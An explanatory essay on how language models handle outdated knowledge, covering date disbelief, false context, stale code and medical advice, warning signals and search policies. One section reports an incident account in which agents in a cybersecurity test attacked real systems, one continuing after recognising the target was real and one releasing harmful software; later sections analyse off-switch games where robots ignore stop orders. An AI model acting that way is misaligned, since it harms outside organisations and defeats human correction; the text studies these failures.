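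Models in the same family also differ in how readily they accept a stated year. Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters gave the year stated in its instructions 98.6% of the time, while the 27-billion version did so 29.6% of the time. The years ranged from 1900 to 2250 and most were implausible, so the larger model's failures are not necessarily a fault. They may not even show disbelief, because the test counts any reply other than the stated year as a failure.

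Google's models may not be unusual. A reader of Google DeepMind's post ran a quick test and found date disbelief in two Gemma models, but not much more than in Qwen3.5-27B. The controlled experiments all used one model, Gemini 3 Flash. They tested document summaries rather than conversations in which a user disputes the date with the model, as Karpathy did.

Training a model on another model's answers instead of its own could make it less capable. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on reasoning written by GPT-4.1. The Qwen model's score on difficult science questions fell further than when it was trained on its own rewrite of the same material. In a larger Qwen model, mixing in the model's own ordinary answers prevented most of the damage.

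They also found that a habit can spread much further when the training examples include a stated reason for it. After they trained a model to put its answers to mathematics questions in a box, it boxed 10.3% of its answers to other questions. When each training answer began with a statement that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure was 94.5%. An irrelevant sentence in the same place gave 62.5%, which they can't explain. By analogy, training answers that explain why the present is later than the training data might work better than examples of correct dates alone. Nobody seems to have tried this on date disbelief.

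### Models that accept false information

Other models have the opposite problem and accept false updates. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, 2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B who the president of the United States is. With no other information, it gave an outdated answer, Joe Biden. They then told it that "Oliver Trump", a fictitious president, had won the 2024 election. The model named him, with higher internal scores than it had given Biden. When they only asked it to think about who had won in 2024, it answered that it didn't know.

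The main experiment used 3,000 questions from two public datasets that come with supporting passages. A language model rewrote the passages to include plausible falsehoods. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 times with the true passage and 15 times with the false one. For most questions, the number of right answers rose towards 15 with the true passage and fell towards zero with the false one.

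Zhou and colleagues then looked at questions that a model mostly got right on its own and mostly got wrong after reading the false passage. A model that noticed the conflict between the passage and its own knowledge should have become less certain. Instead, all three became more certain, by a measure that treats the raw scores of the $K$ likeliest tokens as evidence:

$$\text{uncertainty} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k + 1)}$$

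Here $a_k$ is the score of a token before the model converts its scores into probabilities. The measure changes with the size of the scores, whereas the probabilities depend only on the gaps between them. Scores of 20 and 18 give an uncertainty of 0.05, and scores of 30 and 28 give 0.03, but in both cases the leading token has a probability of 88%. The results therefore don't prove that the models gave their wrong answers higher probability. The models were wrong in nearly every sample, which is better evidence of confident error.

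Suppose a model assigns a prior probability of one in a thousand to the claim that an unfamiliar person is president, and treats a report of it as 20 times as likely if the claim is true than if it is false, as in the earlier example of the article about Pope Leo. One sentence reporting the claim should then raise its probability to about 2%. The Qwen model updated much more than that. One reason to do so is that people usually put a passage in a prompt because they want an answer based on it, and most such passages are true.

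A reader of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wondered whether Gemini's disbelief is a side effect of training it to resist *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides false claims or instructions in text that a model will read. This is only a guess, but resisting deception does conflict with accepting new information, because the more readily a model believes surprising documents, the easier it is both to update and to deceive.

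### When does a model follow the text in front of it?

Researchers use the term *context-memory conflict* for a contradiction between a prompt and what a model has stored. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes it from conflicts between two documents in the same prompt and from conflicts within the model's own knowledge, which appear when the model answers the same question differently depending on the wording. For example, an article about a new pope creates a context-memory conflict if the model has stored his predecessor as the current pope. If the training text covered both popes, the model's own knowledge may conflict even without the article.

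Studies disagree on how often models follow a document that contradicts their memory. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, cites studies in which models often ignored such a document. In contrast, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that four of the five models it tested followed a source that contradicted their training 94% to 100% of the time, and how certain they were beforehand made little difference. Its tests gave models only one source and did not prompt them to recall the trained answer.

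The type of document probably explains some of the disagreement. Many experiments use short, fluent passages written to contradict one fact, and *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites earlier work in which models followed such passages 96% of the time. Models more easily dismiss passages in which a program has swapped one name for another and left the rest incoherent. Assertive wording makes models follow a passage more often in controlled tests, but it is almost unrelated to how they use real documents. Context can also displace knowledge without contradicting it. In another study the paper cites, an unrelated passage made six models abandon an answer they knew in over 60% of cases.

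The claimed authority of a source may also affect whether a model accepts its evidence. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) studies this with prompts that give the wrong colour for a familiar thing, with high or low stated authority. The researchers swap parts of the model's internal activity between the two versions to test which parts affect whether it follows the prompt or its memory. Earlier studies pushed a model towards one or the other by changing a single direction in its activity, but that doesn't show that an unaltered model decides this way. *Memory vs. Context?* describes a similar difficulty with *attention heads*, the units of a model's attention mechanism. Heads that push the model towards the prompt in one test can push it towards memory in another if the conflict changes slightly.

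These experiments measure which answer a model gives, which can differ from how it judges the evidence. When Kaufman asked Gemini about the Department of War, it followed the search results and named the right person, but its reasoning treated those results as possible satire. A test of this kind would still count the model as having accepted them. Such doubt may only take extra time when the question is who holds an office. It could matter much more when a model acts on what it reads, since a model may take greater risks in a setting it considers fictional.

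## What goes wrong when such a model is deployed?

Many safeguards around a deployed model take effect only when the model is unsure, so they miss outdated answers that it gives confidently. An unsure model may search the web, ask the user a question or decline to answer, and its operator may have a person check the least confident answers, as in the help desk example.

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions a day and searches the web whenever its confidence is below 80%. It is 50% confident on 200 obscure questions and would get half of them wrong from memory. It is 95% confident on the other 800 and gets 40 wrong. If every search finds the right answer, searching prevents 100 of the 140 errors. Now suppose the facts behind 100 of the 800 better-known answers change, while the assistant's confidence in them stays at 95%. About 95 answers that used to be right become wrong, and the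 assistant doesn't search for them, so the number of errors that reach users rises from 40 to 135 a day. The assistant still makes 200 searches a day, so an operator who monitors that number would not notice the extra errors.

The same error also reaches everyone who asks. Suppose 10,000 customers put one question to 10,000 human advisers, each with an independent 5% chance of getting it wrong. About 500 customers get a wrong answer, and two customers who compare notes will disagree about one time in ten, which gives them a reason to check. If they ask 10,000 copies of one model instead, and the model makes a stable error, all of them get the same wrong answer, and comparing notes only reassures them. (The operator can correct every copy at once, which nobody can do with 10,000 advisers, but someone has to notice the error first.)

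### Code for a library that has changed

Outdated knowledge is fairly easy to study in software, because developers publish a dated list of changes with each new version. For example, the developers of SciPy, a library of ready-made functions for scientific computing, removed scipy.histogram and told programmers to use another library's version. A model trained on older code may still use the removed function.

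In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes that popular Python libraries made after December 2023. They described each change to 11 models and asked them to write a short program for it, so the study tests whether models apply an update they have just read. The models adopted the change at least partly in 74.64% of programs, and 42.55% of those programs ran, so just under a third of all programs adopted the change and ran. With the library's full documentation in the prompt, the share that ran rose to 66.36%. Asking a model to reason first or to check its own code added about 11 percentage points.

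Repeating old code explains only some of the failures to adopt a change. Of these failures, 16.4% used the old interface, while 42.1% were omissions. Of the 270 changes, 97 introduced new functions, which had no earlier version for a model to recall. The models, which include CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, are also old by the standards of 2026. Ashik and colleagues warn that models may confidently write outdated code, but they measured only whether the code adopted the change and whether it ran. They cite an earlier study in which models without up-to-date information used deprecated functions (those due for removal) in 25% to 38% of cases.

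Programmers have one safeguard that works even when the model signals no uncertainty. A call to a removed function produces an error when it runs. But if a function keeps its name and changes its behaviour, code written for the old version may run without an error and return a different result.

### Superseded medical advice and overruled cases

A patient who follows a model's outdated advice may get no warning that it is outdated. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight models on questions drawn from Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on a medical question and are often updated. The verdict on 512 questions had changed between editions. In 2011, for example, reviewers found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but in 2019 they concluded that the drugs may help. The models had to choose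 between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", and they gave the outdated verdict 32.0% to 40.6% of the time.

Giving an outdated verdict is weak evidence of outdated knowledge, because a model choosing at random would do so a third of the time. Six of the eight models matched the outdated verdicts better than the latest ones, by up to 4.8 points, but Llama 3.3 matched the latest ones better by 7.4 points. Of the outdated verdicts, 46% were "not enough information", so an outdated answer in this test is often the more cautious one.

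Most of the changes happened before the models' training cutoffs, so the models could have learned about them. Vladika and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training data and found that older reviews appeared more often than newer ones, which may have kept the old verdicts dominant. They scored the verdicts but did not measure confidence.

Even when a model has the new guidance in front of it, it may apply only part of it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models the updated text for 1,709 revised recommendations. The results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, were:

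| What the reply did | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Recognised that the guidance had changed | 90.8% |
| Gave clinically correct advice | 80.2% |
| Fully incorporated the change | 58.5% |

The strongest model still had a gap of 20.1 points between recognising a change and fully incorporating it. When Zeng and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to prioritise the revised evidence, it kept less outdated content and gave correct advice more often, but the share of changes it fully incorporated did not rise significantly. These figures describe the content of the replies, not the models' confidence. Still, a doctor could easily miss a partial update, because a reply that cites the new guideline looks current throughout. Copilot's reply about the pope was also only partly updated, although it mentioned his death.

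A persuasive explanation can also make it harder to notice that a recommendation is outdated. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this risk in cancer care, where a model may defend an old treatment with evidence that was valid under earlier standards. The paper presents this as a possible failure and does not report how often it happens.

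Court rulings go out of date too. In *Chevron* (1984), the US Supreme Court told judges to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Courts cited the case thousands of times before the Supreme Court overruled it in June 2024, so a model with an earlier cutoff would have learned it as settled law. A lawyer who only checks whether the cases in a chatbot's answer exist will catch an invented case but miss this problem, because *Chevron* is a real case and its text hasn't changed. The missing information is in another document, as with the contract that redefines "Trademarks". The code and medical results don't show how often models rely on overruled cases, or how confident they are when they do.

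### Agents that mistake a real system for an exercise

An agent is a model that takes actions through software tools, so it can do harm before anyone reads its answer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes agents that acted on a false belief about their setting. The company was testing whether its Claude models could break into a machine on a practice network and find a hidden piece of text. It told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in total.

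According to Anthropic, the models did take the real systems for parts of the exercise, at least at first. They differed in what they did when signs appeared that the systems were real:

| Model | Runs | What it noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | That the target was a real system | Continued the attack in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | That its plan would be a real attack if this was the real internet | Decided that it was in a simulation and went ahead |
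| Internal research model | 1 | That the target had no connection with the exercise | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 comes closest to the confident errors described so far. It gave two reasons for concluding that the internet was simulated: it did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, and the systems showed a date in 2026. The organisations and the date were both real. Gemini 3 made the same mistake of treating the date as proof of a staged setting. Mythos 5 then released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. When automated security scanners began to run the software, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise, and so misread evidence that might have corrected its mistake.

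But the false belief came mainly from Anthropic telling the models something untrue about their setting, not from their training. A model usually has good reason to accept what its developer says. Such exercises also often include realistic details, so a realistic target was weak evidence that anything was wrong.

A false belief explains Opus 4.7's behaviour less well, because the model recognised in its reasoning that the target was real and carried on. Anthropic writes that in such runs the model assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but its description of the four runs reports that assumption in only two. In the other two, the model may have understood its situation and continued anyway.

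Only the most recent of the three models stopped, which could mean that newer models handle such signs better. But this is Anthropic's own account of six runs with different tasks, and the company says it would need more testing to be confident in that conclusion.

Even a model that is nearly sure it is in a simulation should stop if it weighs the possible harm. Suppose finishing the exercise is worth 1 point and attacking a real company costs 1,000. If $p$ is the chance that the target is real, the average value of going ahead is

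$$(1-p) - 1000p$$

which is positive only when $p$ is below about 0.1%. A model that is 99% sure of being in a simulation should therefore stop and ask. Mythos 5 raised the right question early in its run, settled it on poor evidence and never returned to it.

Only one of the three models stopped because of its own doubts, and by then it had already broken into a company's system. The website hosting Mythos 5's software automatically removed the software after about an hour. Anthropic discovered the rest in July when it reviewed its records, although the earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed nothing. Anthropic says the monitoring and filters on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, but the tests ran without them.

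### An off switch that depends on doubt

Some proposals for keeping AI systems under human control rely on the system's uncertainty to give it a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a human, but which is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human, where $U$ may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human, who knows $U$, lets it go ahead when $U$ is positive and switches it off when $U$ is negative.

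Acting at once has an expected value of $E[U]$, and waiting has an expected value of $E[\max(U,0)]$, because the human blocks every harmful action. If the robot expects the action to be good on average, its gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - E[U] = E[\max(-U,0)]$$

which is the average harm that the robot expects a veto to prevent. For a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this becomes

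$$\Delta = \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma) - \mu\,\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of a point. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the gain is $2 \times 0.352 - 0.309$, or about 0.40. The table keeps the mean at 1 and narrows the spread.

| Standard deviation | Chance of harm, as the robot sees it | Gain from allowing a veto | Highest human error rate at which waiting pays |
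|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.00003% | 0.00000001 | 0.000001% |

The formula uses only the robot's beliefs. If the action's true value is −10, a veto would save 10 points, but the robot with a standard deviation of 0.2 would still estimate the gain from a veto at one hundred-millionth of a point.

That robot would still wait for a human who never makes mistakes, because waiting for such a human never makes the outcome worse. But it would stop waiting if asking had any noticeable drawback, or if it thought the human might choose wrongly. The last column assumes that the human is equally likely to choose wrongly whatever the stakes. With a standard deviation of 2, the robot still waits for a human who is wrong one time in five, but with a standard deviation of 0.2, it overrides anyone who is wrong more than about once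 in 90 million decisions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a subtler model, in which the human errs more often when less is at stake, and reach a similar conclusion. They prove that a robot certain of $U$ should wait only if the human is perfectly rational. Sometimes the robot is right not to wait. In their example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also found that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

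Designers can't solve this by making a robot doubt everything. In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra doubt made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

The game concerns doubt about what a person wants, but a wrong belief about the facts can remove that doubt. Suppose a medical robot knows that a patient wants to recover and is sure that a drug is safe because the guidelines in its training data recommended it. The robot is then confident about the value of giving the drug, but that belief may be badly wrong if the guidelines have since changed. The patient's doctor may know about the change, but the robot expects to gain almost nothing from asking.

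### Doubt about the wrong thing

A robot can also be quite uncertain and still ignore an order to stop. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed this with an extended version of the game. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a family of games in which a robot learns what a human wants.) The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. Only the human knows $\theta$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action either gains 2 or loses 50.

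In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates $2 + 52\theta$ instead. It is still uncertain whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54, but both values are higher than those of the safe action and shutting down, so no order can change its choice. In half of these cases, or 5% of the total, $\theta$ is 1 and the human loses 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, and since the human can never gain more than 2, the average is negative whatever orders the human gives.

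Carey says a small modification would produce the same problem with a wrong prior. For example, suppose the formula is correct but the robot's prior gives $\theta = 1$ a probability of zero. The robot is then sure that the risky action is worth 2. No evidence can raise a probability of zero (Cromwell's rule), so the robot attributes any order to stop to human error.

A little doubt about $\theta$ would be enough to prevent this. Carey's robot assumes that the human gives a random order less than 1% of the time, so with two possible orders, the chance of a wrong one is less than 0.5%. An order to take the safe action is therefore at least 199 times as likely if $\theta$ is 1 as if it is not. If the prior for $\theta = 1$ is one in a thousand, the order raises the probability to about 17%. The risky action then has an expected value of about −6.6, so the robot obeys. It would obey with any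 prior above about one in 10,000.

It is hard to know in advance where that doubt will be needed. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) found that a robot obeys too little when its model leaves out something the human cares about, and obeys more when the model includes irrelevant factors. The paper therefore favours more complex models. It also proposed a check, loosely similar to Box's, in which the robot follows orders for a trial period and keeps obeying if its model predicted those orders badly.

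In Carey's counterexample, a robot cannot tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. Each time the human picks the good one, the robot's prediction looks correct, so the robot passes the check. It then carries out the bad action every time.

In a LessWrong discussion of these games, one researcher replies that any method can fail if people build it wrongly. The researcher would rather have an assistant that asks only when it is unsure than one that asks about everything, provided that its uncertainty is calibrated. That condition is hard to meet for outdated knowledge, because a model can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident about facts that have changed. Another participant suggests methods such as SafeBayes, which only slows the growth of false confidence, or considering many different models at once, which helps only if one of them is close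 enough to the truth.

Carey's alternative is a shutdown mechanism that works however confident the rest of the robot is. In his game, the human can order the safe action and then shut the robot down if it disobeys. This earns 1 point when the robot works properly and 0 when it is faulty, an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot that can avoid the off switch will do so, because it expects to gain by staying on. A large reward for shutting down would make even a working robot shut itself down. If the reward only makes up for what the robot expects to lose by shutting down, even a trivial benefit from avoiding the switch can lead the robot to avoid it. Carey therefore calls for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and a robot with no incentive to remove it.

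A later proposal, Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, also keeps obedience from depending on doubt about the task. It gives an agent separate goals for deferring to people and preserving access to its off switch, and ranks both above its task. Nayebi describes this as the first complete formal solution for the off-switch game. Growing confidence in the task would not weaken such an agent's reason to defer, but the agent would still have to recognise that an order was real and came from a real person. Mythos 5 mistook real security scanners for part of an exercise, and an agent that made the same mistake about its operator might ignore a genuine order to stop.

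## How can anyone tell that a model's knowledge no longer applies, and what helps?

Many safeguards miss changed facts because they trigger only when the model is unsure. Operators can also watch other warning signals. The table shows what sets off each signal and whether it could, in principle, detect a new answer to a question whose wording hasn't changed, such as "Who is the Pope?".

| Warning signal | What sets it off | Can it pick up a new answer to an unchanged question? |
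|---|---|---|
| High answer entropy, or disagreement among repeated samples | The model spreads its probability over several answers | No |
| Low stated confidence | The model writes a low number | No |
| Detector of unusual inputs | The input looks unlike the training data | No, because the question looks the same |
| Disagreement within an ensemble or with a second model | The models learned different things | Only if one of them learned from newer text |
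| Internal probe | The model's activity resembles its activity on changed facts in the probe's training examples | No, if the change came after the cutoff and left no trace in the training text |
| Expected rate of change | Facts of this kind change often, or much time has passed | No, but it can give the right amount of doubt on average |
| Retrieved documents | A document contradicts the model's answer | Yes, if someone wrote it after the change |
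| Observed outcomes | The answer turns out to be wrong | Yes, but only after the error |

By the two-worlds argument, a signal can detect a particular change only if it uses information that resulted from that change. Some other signals can still help rank questions by risk.

### Detectors of unusual inputs

An input detector scores how unusual an input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Inputs from a different source than the training data are called *out-of-distribution*. Most detectors reuse a classifier already trained to sort familiar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither of the two common designs measures whether an input is out-of-distribution.

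One design uses the classifier's features, the list of numbers $e(x)$ that it computes from an input $x$ before it picks a label. A typical score is the distance from these features to the nearest class average:

$$d(x) = \min_c \,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$, and $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to directions in which the training examples vary little. The score works only if the classifier has learned features that set the new input apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs and its features placed the dogs among the cats.

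The other design treats the classifier's uncertainty as the warning. But classifiers are also uncertain about some familiar photographs, because these show several objects and have more than one correct label. Uncertainty distinguished such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, and on average the detectors also wrongly accepted over 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

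Detection was even worse on text. The language model BART had learned to judge with 96% accuracy whether one sentence follows from another. At the same threshold, the detectors accepted more than 95% of the examples from one unfamiliar dataset and 92% from another. A detector guessing at random would accept 95%.

Detection improves only slowly as models get larger. Even with the largest image model, a classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures had an AUROC below 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Training the model to be unsure about a collection of odd pictures improved detection on most tests, but it lowered accuracy by over 10% on pictures that looked different and still belonged to a known class. That is a drawback because operators often want a model to handle a blurred photograph correctly, not just flag it.

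A language model also assigns a probability to the user's question, so an operator could flag improbable questions. A simple example from Li and colleagues shows why a model that estimates probability well may still be poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers distributed normally around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model that best fits the familiar numbers is centred on 0. It flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model centred far below 0 fits the familiar numbers badly, but it gives larger numbers lower probabilities, so it flags them first and has an AUROC of 0.92.

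Even a perfect input detector would miss the papal succession, because the question "Who is the pope?" is the same before and after it. Input detectors work better for changes that alter the input, such as a new product name or a type of document the model has never processed.

### Ensembles and second models

An *ensemble* is a group of models whose predictions the operator averages. In a common version, developers train the same network several times from different random starting weights. According to Google PAIR, this helps with strange inputs because training barely constrains what a network predicts far from its data, so each network may be overconfident in a different answer. If three digit classifiers are given a picture of a shoe and each assigns 99% probability to a different digit, their average gives each of those digits only about 33%.

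When a fact is outdated, the training text leads all the networks to the same answer. If five models learned from text that ends in March 2025 and each gives a 95% probability that Francis is pope, their average is also 95%.

Li and colleagues found that extra training data can even make this kind of uncertainty less useful. They used a Bayesian method that, like an ensemble, measures how much plausible versions of a classifier disagree. As the classifier learned from more pictures of airplanes, dogs and trucks, the plausible versions became more alike, and the method got worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures until it did about as badly as a single model.

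An identity from information theory states exactly what averaging can gain. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, use it to study ensembles of networks that make predictions from tables of data. If $L_k$ is the expected log loss of model $k$ and $\bar L$ is the loss of the averaged prediction, then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k = \bar L + \Delta, \qquad \Delta \ge 0$$

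and $\Delta$ is zero only if all the models agree on every answer that could be true. Disagreement among the models therefore reveals the part of their error that averaging can remove, but not the part they share.

Suppose five outdated models each give Leo XIV a probability of 1%. Each has a log loss of 4.61, and so does their averaged prediction, so $\Delta$ is 0. If a newer model that gives Leo 95% replaces one of them, the five losses average 3.69, but the averaged prediction gives Leo about 20%, for a loss of 1.62. The disagreement also gives the operator a reason to search. A second model can therefore help with changed facts if it has a later cutoff.

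### What a prior can and cannot express

Hülskamp and colleagues studied *prior-data fitted networks*, which are useful here because their prior is written down, unlike a language model's. Such a network learns from a huge number of artificial tables generated by a program. It then takes a new table with some labels missing, such as patient records without a diagnosis, and predicts the missing labels in a single pass. Training pushes it towards the prediction Bayes' rule would give with the program's tables as the prior.

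Let $\Pi$ be the distribution of tasks in training and $\Pi'$ the distribution in use, where a task includes how many examples the table contains. Hülskamp and colleagues split the tasks in use into two parts:

$$\Pi' = \lambda\,\tilde\Pi + (1-\lambda)\,\Pi'_{\perp}$$

The prior can express a share $\lambda$ of the tasks, and reweighting the training tasks could produce that part, $\tilde\Pi$. The remaining tasks, $\Pi'_{\perp}$, have a probability of exactly zero under the prior, so no reweighting can produce them.

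The network's *excess loss* is its average log loss minus that of an oracle that knows the true rule behind every task. Under mild conditions, Hülskamp and colleagues prove that for every such network

$$\text{excess loss} = \mathcal{P} + \lambda\,(\mathcal{A} + \mathcal{C} + \Gamma) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{O}$$

| Term | What it measures | Can it be negative? |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, $\mathcal{P}$ | Distance from the tasks in use to the closest tasks the prior can express | No |
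| Amortization, $\mathcal{A}$ | How far the network falls short of exact Bayes on its training tasks | No |
| Context, $\mathcal{C}$ | What even exact Bayes loses because a table has limited examples | No |
| Transport, $\Gamma$ | Extra loss if the tasks in use are more often ones the network does badly | Yes |
| Off-support, $\mathcal{O}$ | On tasks the prior can't express, the network's loss beyond that of the closest expressible task | Yes |

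Training controls only $\mathcal{A}$. Coverage error is zero only if the prior can express every task the model is used for, and better training on the same artificial tables does not reduce it. The off-support term can be negative because a network sometimes generalises beyond its prior.

The earlier learner that considered only coins with a heads probability of 0.3 or 0.6 is a simple case. A fair coin is outside the learner's prior, so $\lambda$ is 0. After many flips, the learner settles on 0.6 and loses 0.0204 more per flip than an oracle. All of this extra loss is coverage error.

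By analogy, a language model's prior can probably express a papal succession, since the model can name Leo once an article mentions him. The error would then be mostly transport error, because people ask about successions after the cutoff more often than the model learns to expect from its training text. A change that the model could never represent would cause coverage error instead. Nobody can yet calculate this split for a language model, and Hülskamp and colleagues write that measuring the prior-related terms is an open problem even for their own networks.

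Their ensembles, which averaged the predictions of four to eight networks, beat the average member by 1.7% to 3.1% on a measure based on log loss, for tables within the training range. But beyond a certain amount, more training data removed little of the disagreement, lowering the share of conflicting predictions in one type of network only from 9.1% to 7.6%. Disagreement was higher on datasets outside the prior, so it can warn of unfamiliar tasks, but it doesn't measure the errors all the networks share.

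### Telling the model the date

A system prompt can tell the model the date of the conversation, which it can't learn in training. According to Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026), Anthropic is the only major AI company that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. An early example is Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Haiku 3* (2024), which states the date and a knowledge cutoff of August 2023, and asks the model to answer as a "highly informed individual" from that month would if they were talking to someone in the present.

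Two years later, Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains a more detailed instruction for a model with a cutoff at the end of May 2026. If a user asks who holds an office, the model should give its latest information, note that it may be outdated and suggest a web search. It should neither confirm nor deny events after the cutoff that it can't check. Because the type of question triggers the instruction, it applies however confident the model is.

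OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the impact of errors. For an outdated fact, this works only if something other than the model's own confidence prompts it to express uncertainty.

Developers can also put missing facts into the prompt. The February 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 included a statement that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Willison explains that the model would otherwise deny that he was president, because of its cutoff and because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won in 2020. The Opus 5 prompt includes a statement that Anthropic suspended access to two other models in June 2026, after the cutoff, and an instruction not to deny it. Someone has to choose each fact by hand, so this method can cover only a few changes.

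Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of whether these prompts reduce outdated answers. The nearest results give reasons for doubt. Stating a date changed the year that some models named much more than it changed their verb tenses, and Gemini 3 treated a correct date as a sign that it was being tested. Anthropic's *System prompts* says the published prompts cover only some chats with web search switched off, and that updates to them don't apply to the API, through which other developers use the models. Those developers have to supply the date and the warnings themselves.

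Even a model that follows such a prompt perfectly will give the same warning about officeholders who have left and those who are still in office. The warning gives users a reason to check the answer, but they have to do so themselves.

### Searching by the kind of fact

The checking can be automatic if the system searches whenever a fact is likely to have changed, instead of whenever the model is unsure. Let $p$ be the chance that the fact has changed, $c$ the cost of a wrong answer and $s$ the cost of a search. If a search always finds the right answer, it is worth making when

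$$p \times c > s$$

Suppose a search costs 1 cent in computing and delay, and a wrong answer costs a help desk 20 cents of staff time. The system should search when the chance that the answer has changed exceeds 5%. For an office whose holder changes every two years on average, the constant-rate formula gives a 53% chance of a change within eighteen months of the cutoff. The expected cost of answering from memory is then 10.6 cents, so the system should search.

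Setting $p = 1 - e^{-ht}$ and solving for $t$ gives the age at which searching starts to pay:

$$t^{*} = -\frac{\ln(1 - s/c)}{h}$$

| Average time between changes | Search once knowledge is older than, if an error costs 20 cents | If an error costs 20 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 2.6 years | 9 days |
| 10 years | 6 months | 2 days |
| 2 years | 5 weeks | 9 hours |
| 6 months | 9 days | 2 hours |

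Developers usually release a model months after its cutoff, so when errors would be serious, the system should search for every kind of fact listed in the table from the first day. An operator could estimate $h$ from a dated database such as Wikidata and raise the estimate around elections or yearly product launches.

The model's confidence can still help, because what it learned may have been wrong from the start. A reasonable estimate of the chance that an answer is correct now is the model's confidence multiplied by the chance that nothing has changed. Suppose a model is 95% sure who holds an office that changes hands every two years on average. After eighteen months, the estimate is $0.95 \times 0.47$, or 45%. A system that searches whenever the estimate is below 80% would then look up the answer, which it would not have done using the original 95%.

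The assistant in the earlier example answers 1,000 questions a day, searches on the 200 where it is unsure, and makes 135 errors after 100 well-known facts have changed. Suppose all 100 are among another 200 questions, about officeholders, prices and the newest versions of products. If the assistant also searches on those 200, and every search succeeds, its errors fall to 30 a day, but it does twice as many searches.

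Anthropic seems to have adopted a rule of this kind for chats with web search. It doesn't publish the prompts for those chats, but *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, an unofficial copy from April 2026, has a new "search_first" section at the top of the model's instructions. In unofficial copies, the section requires the model to search before it answers any factual question about the present, even when it is confident of the answer.

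Searching doesn't always help, as the EBU and Tom's Guide tests showed. If the model finds and uses the right answer in only 80% of searches, the gain from searching falls to $0.8 \times p \times c$.

A sign in the text can suggest that a word has been redefined, just as an expected rate of change can suggest that a fact is out of date. In contracts, that sign is often a capital letter, so a system that reads them could fetch the definition of every capitalised term, including those that look familiar. This may help, since giving models the source's definition corrected most of their errors on the made-up vocabulary.

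### Agents that write down their beliefs and test them

An agent that acts in the world can learn about a change from the results of its actions. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, built a system that keeps a language model's weights fixed and stores what the agent learns about its surroundings as separate written rules. Each rule has the form

$$C \land A \Rightarrow Y$$

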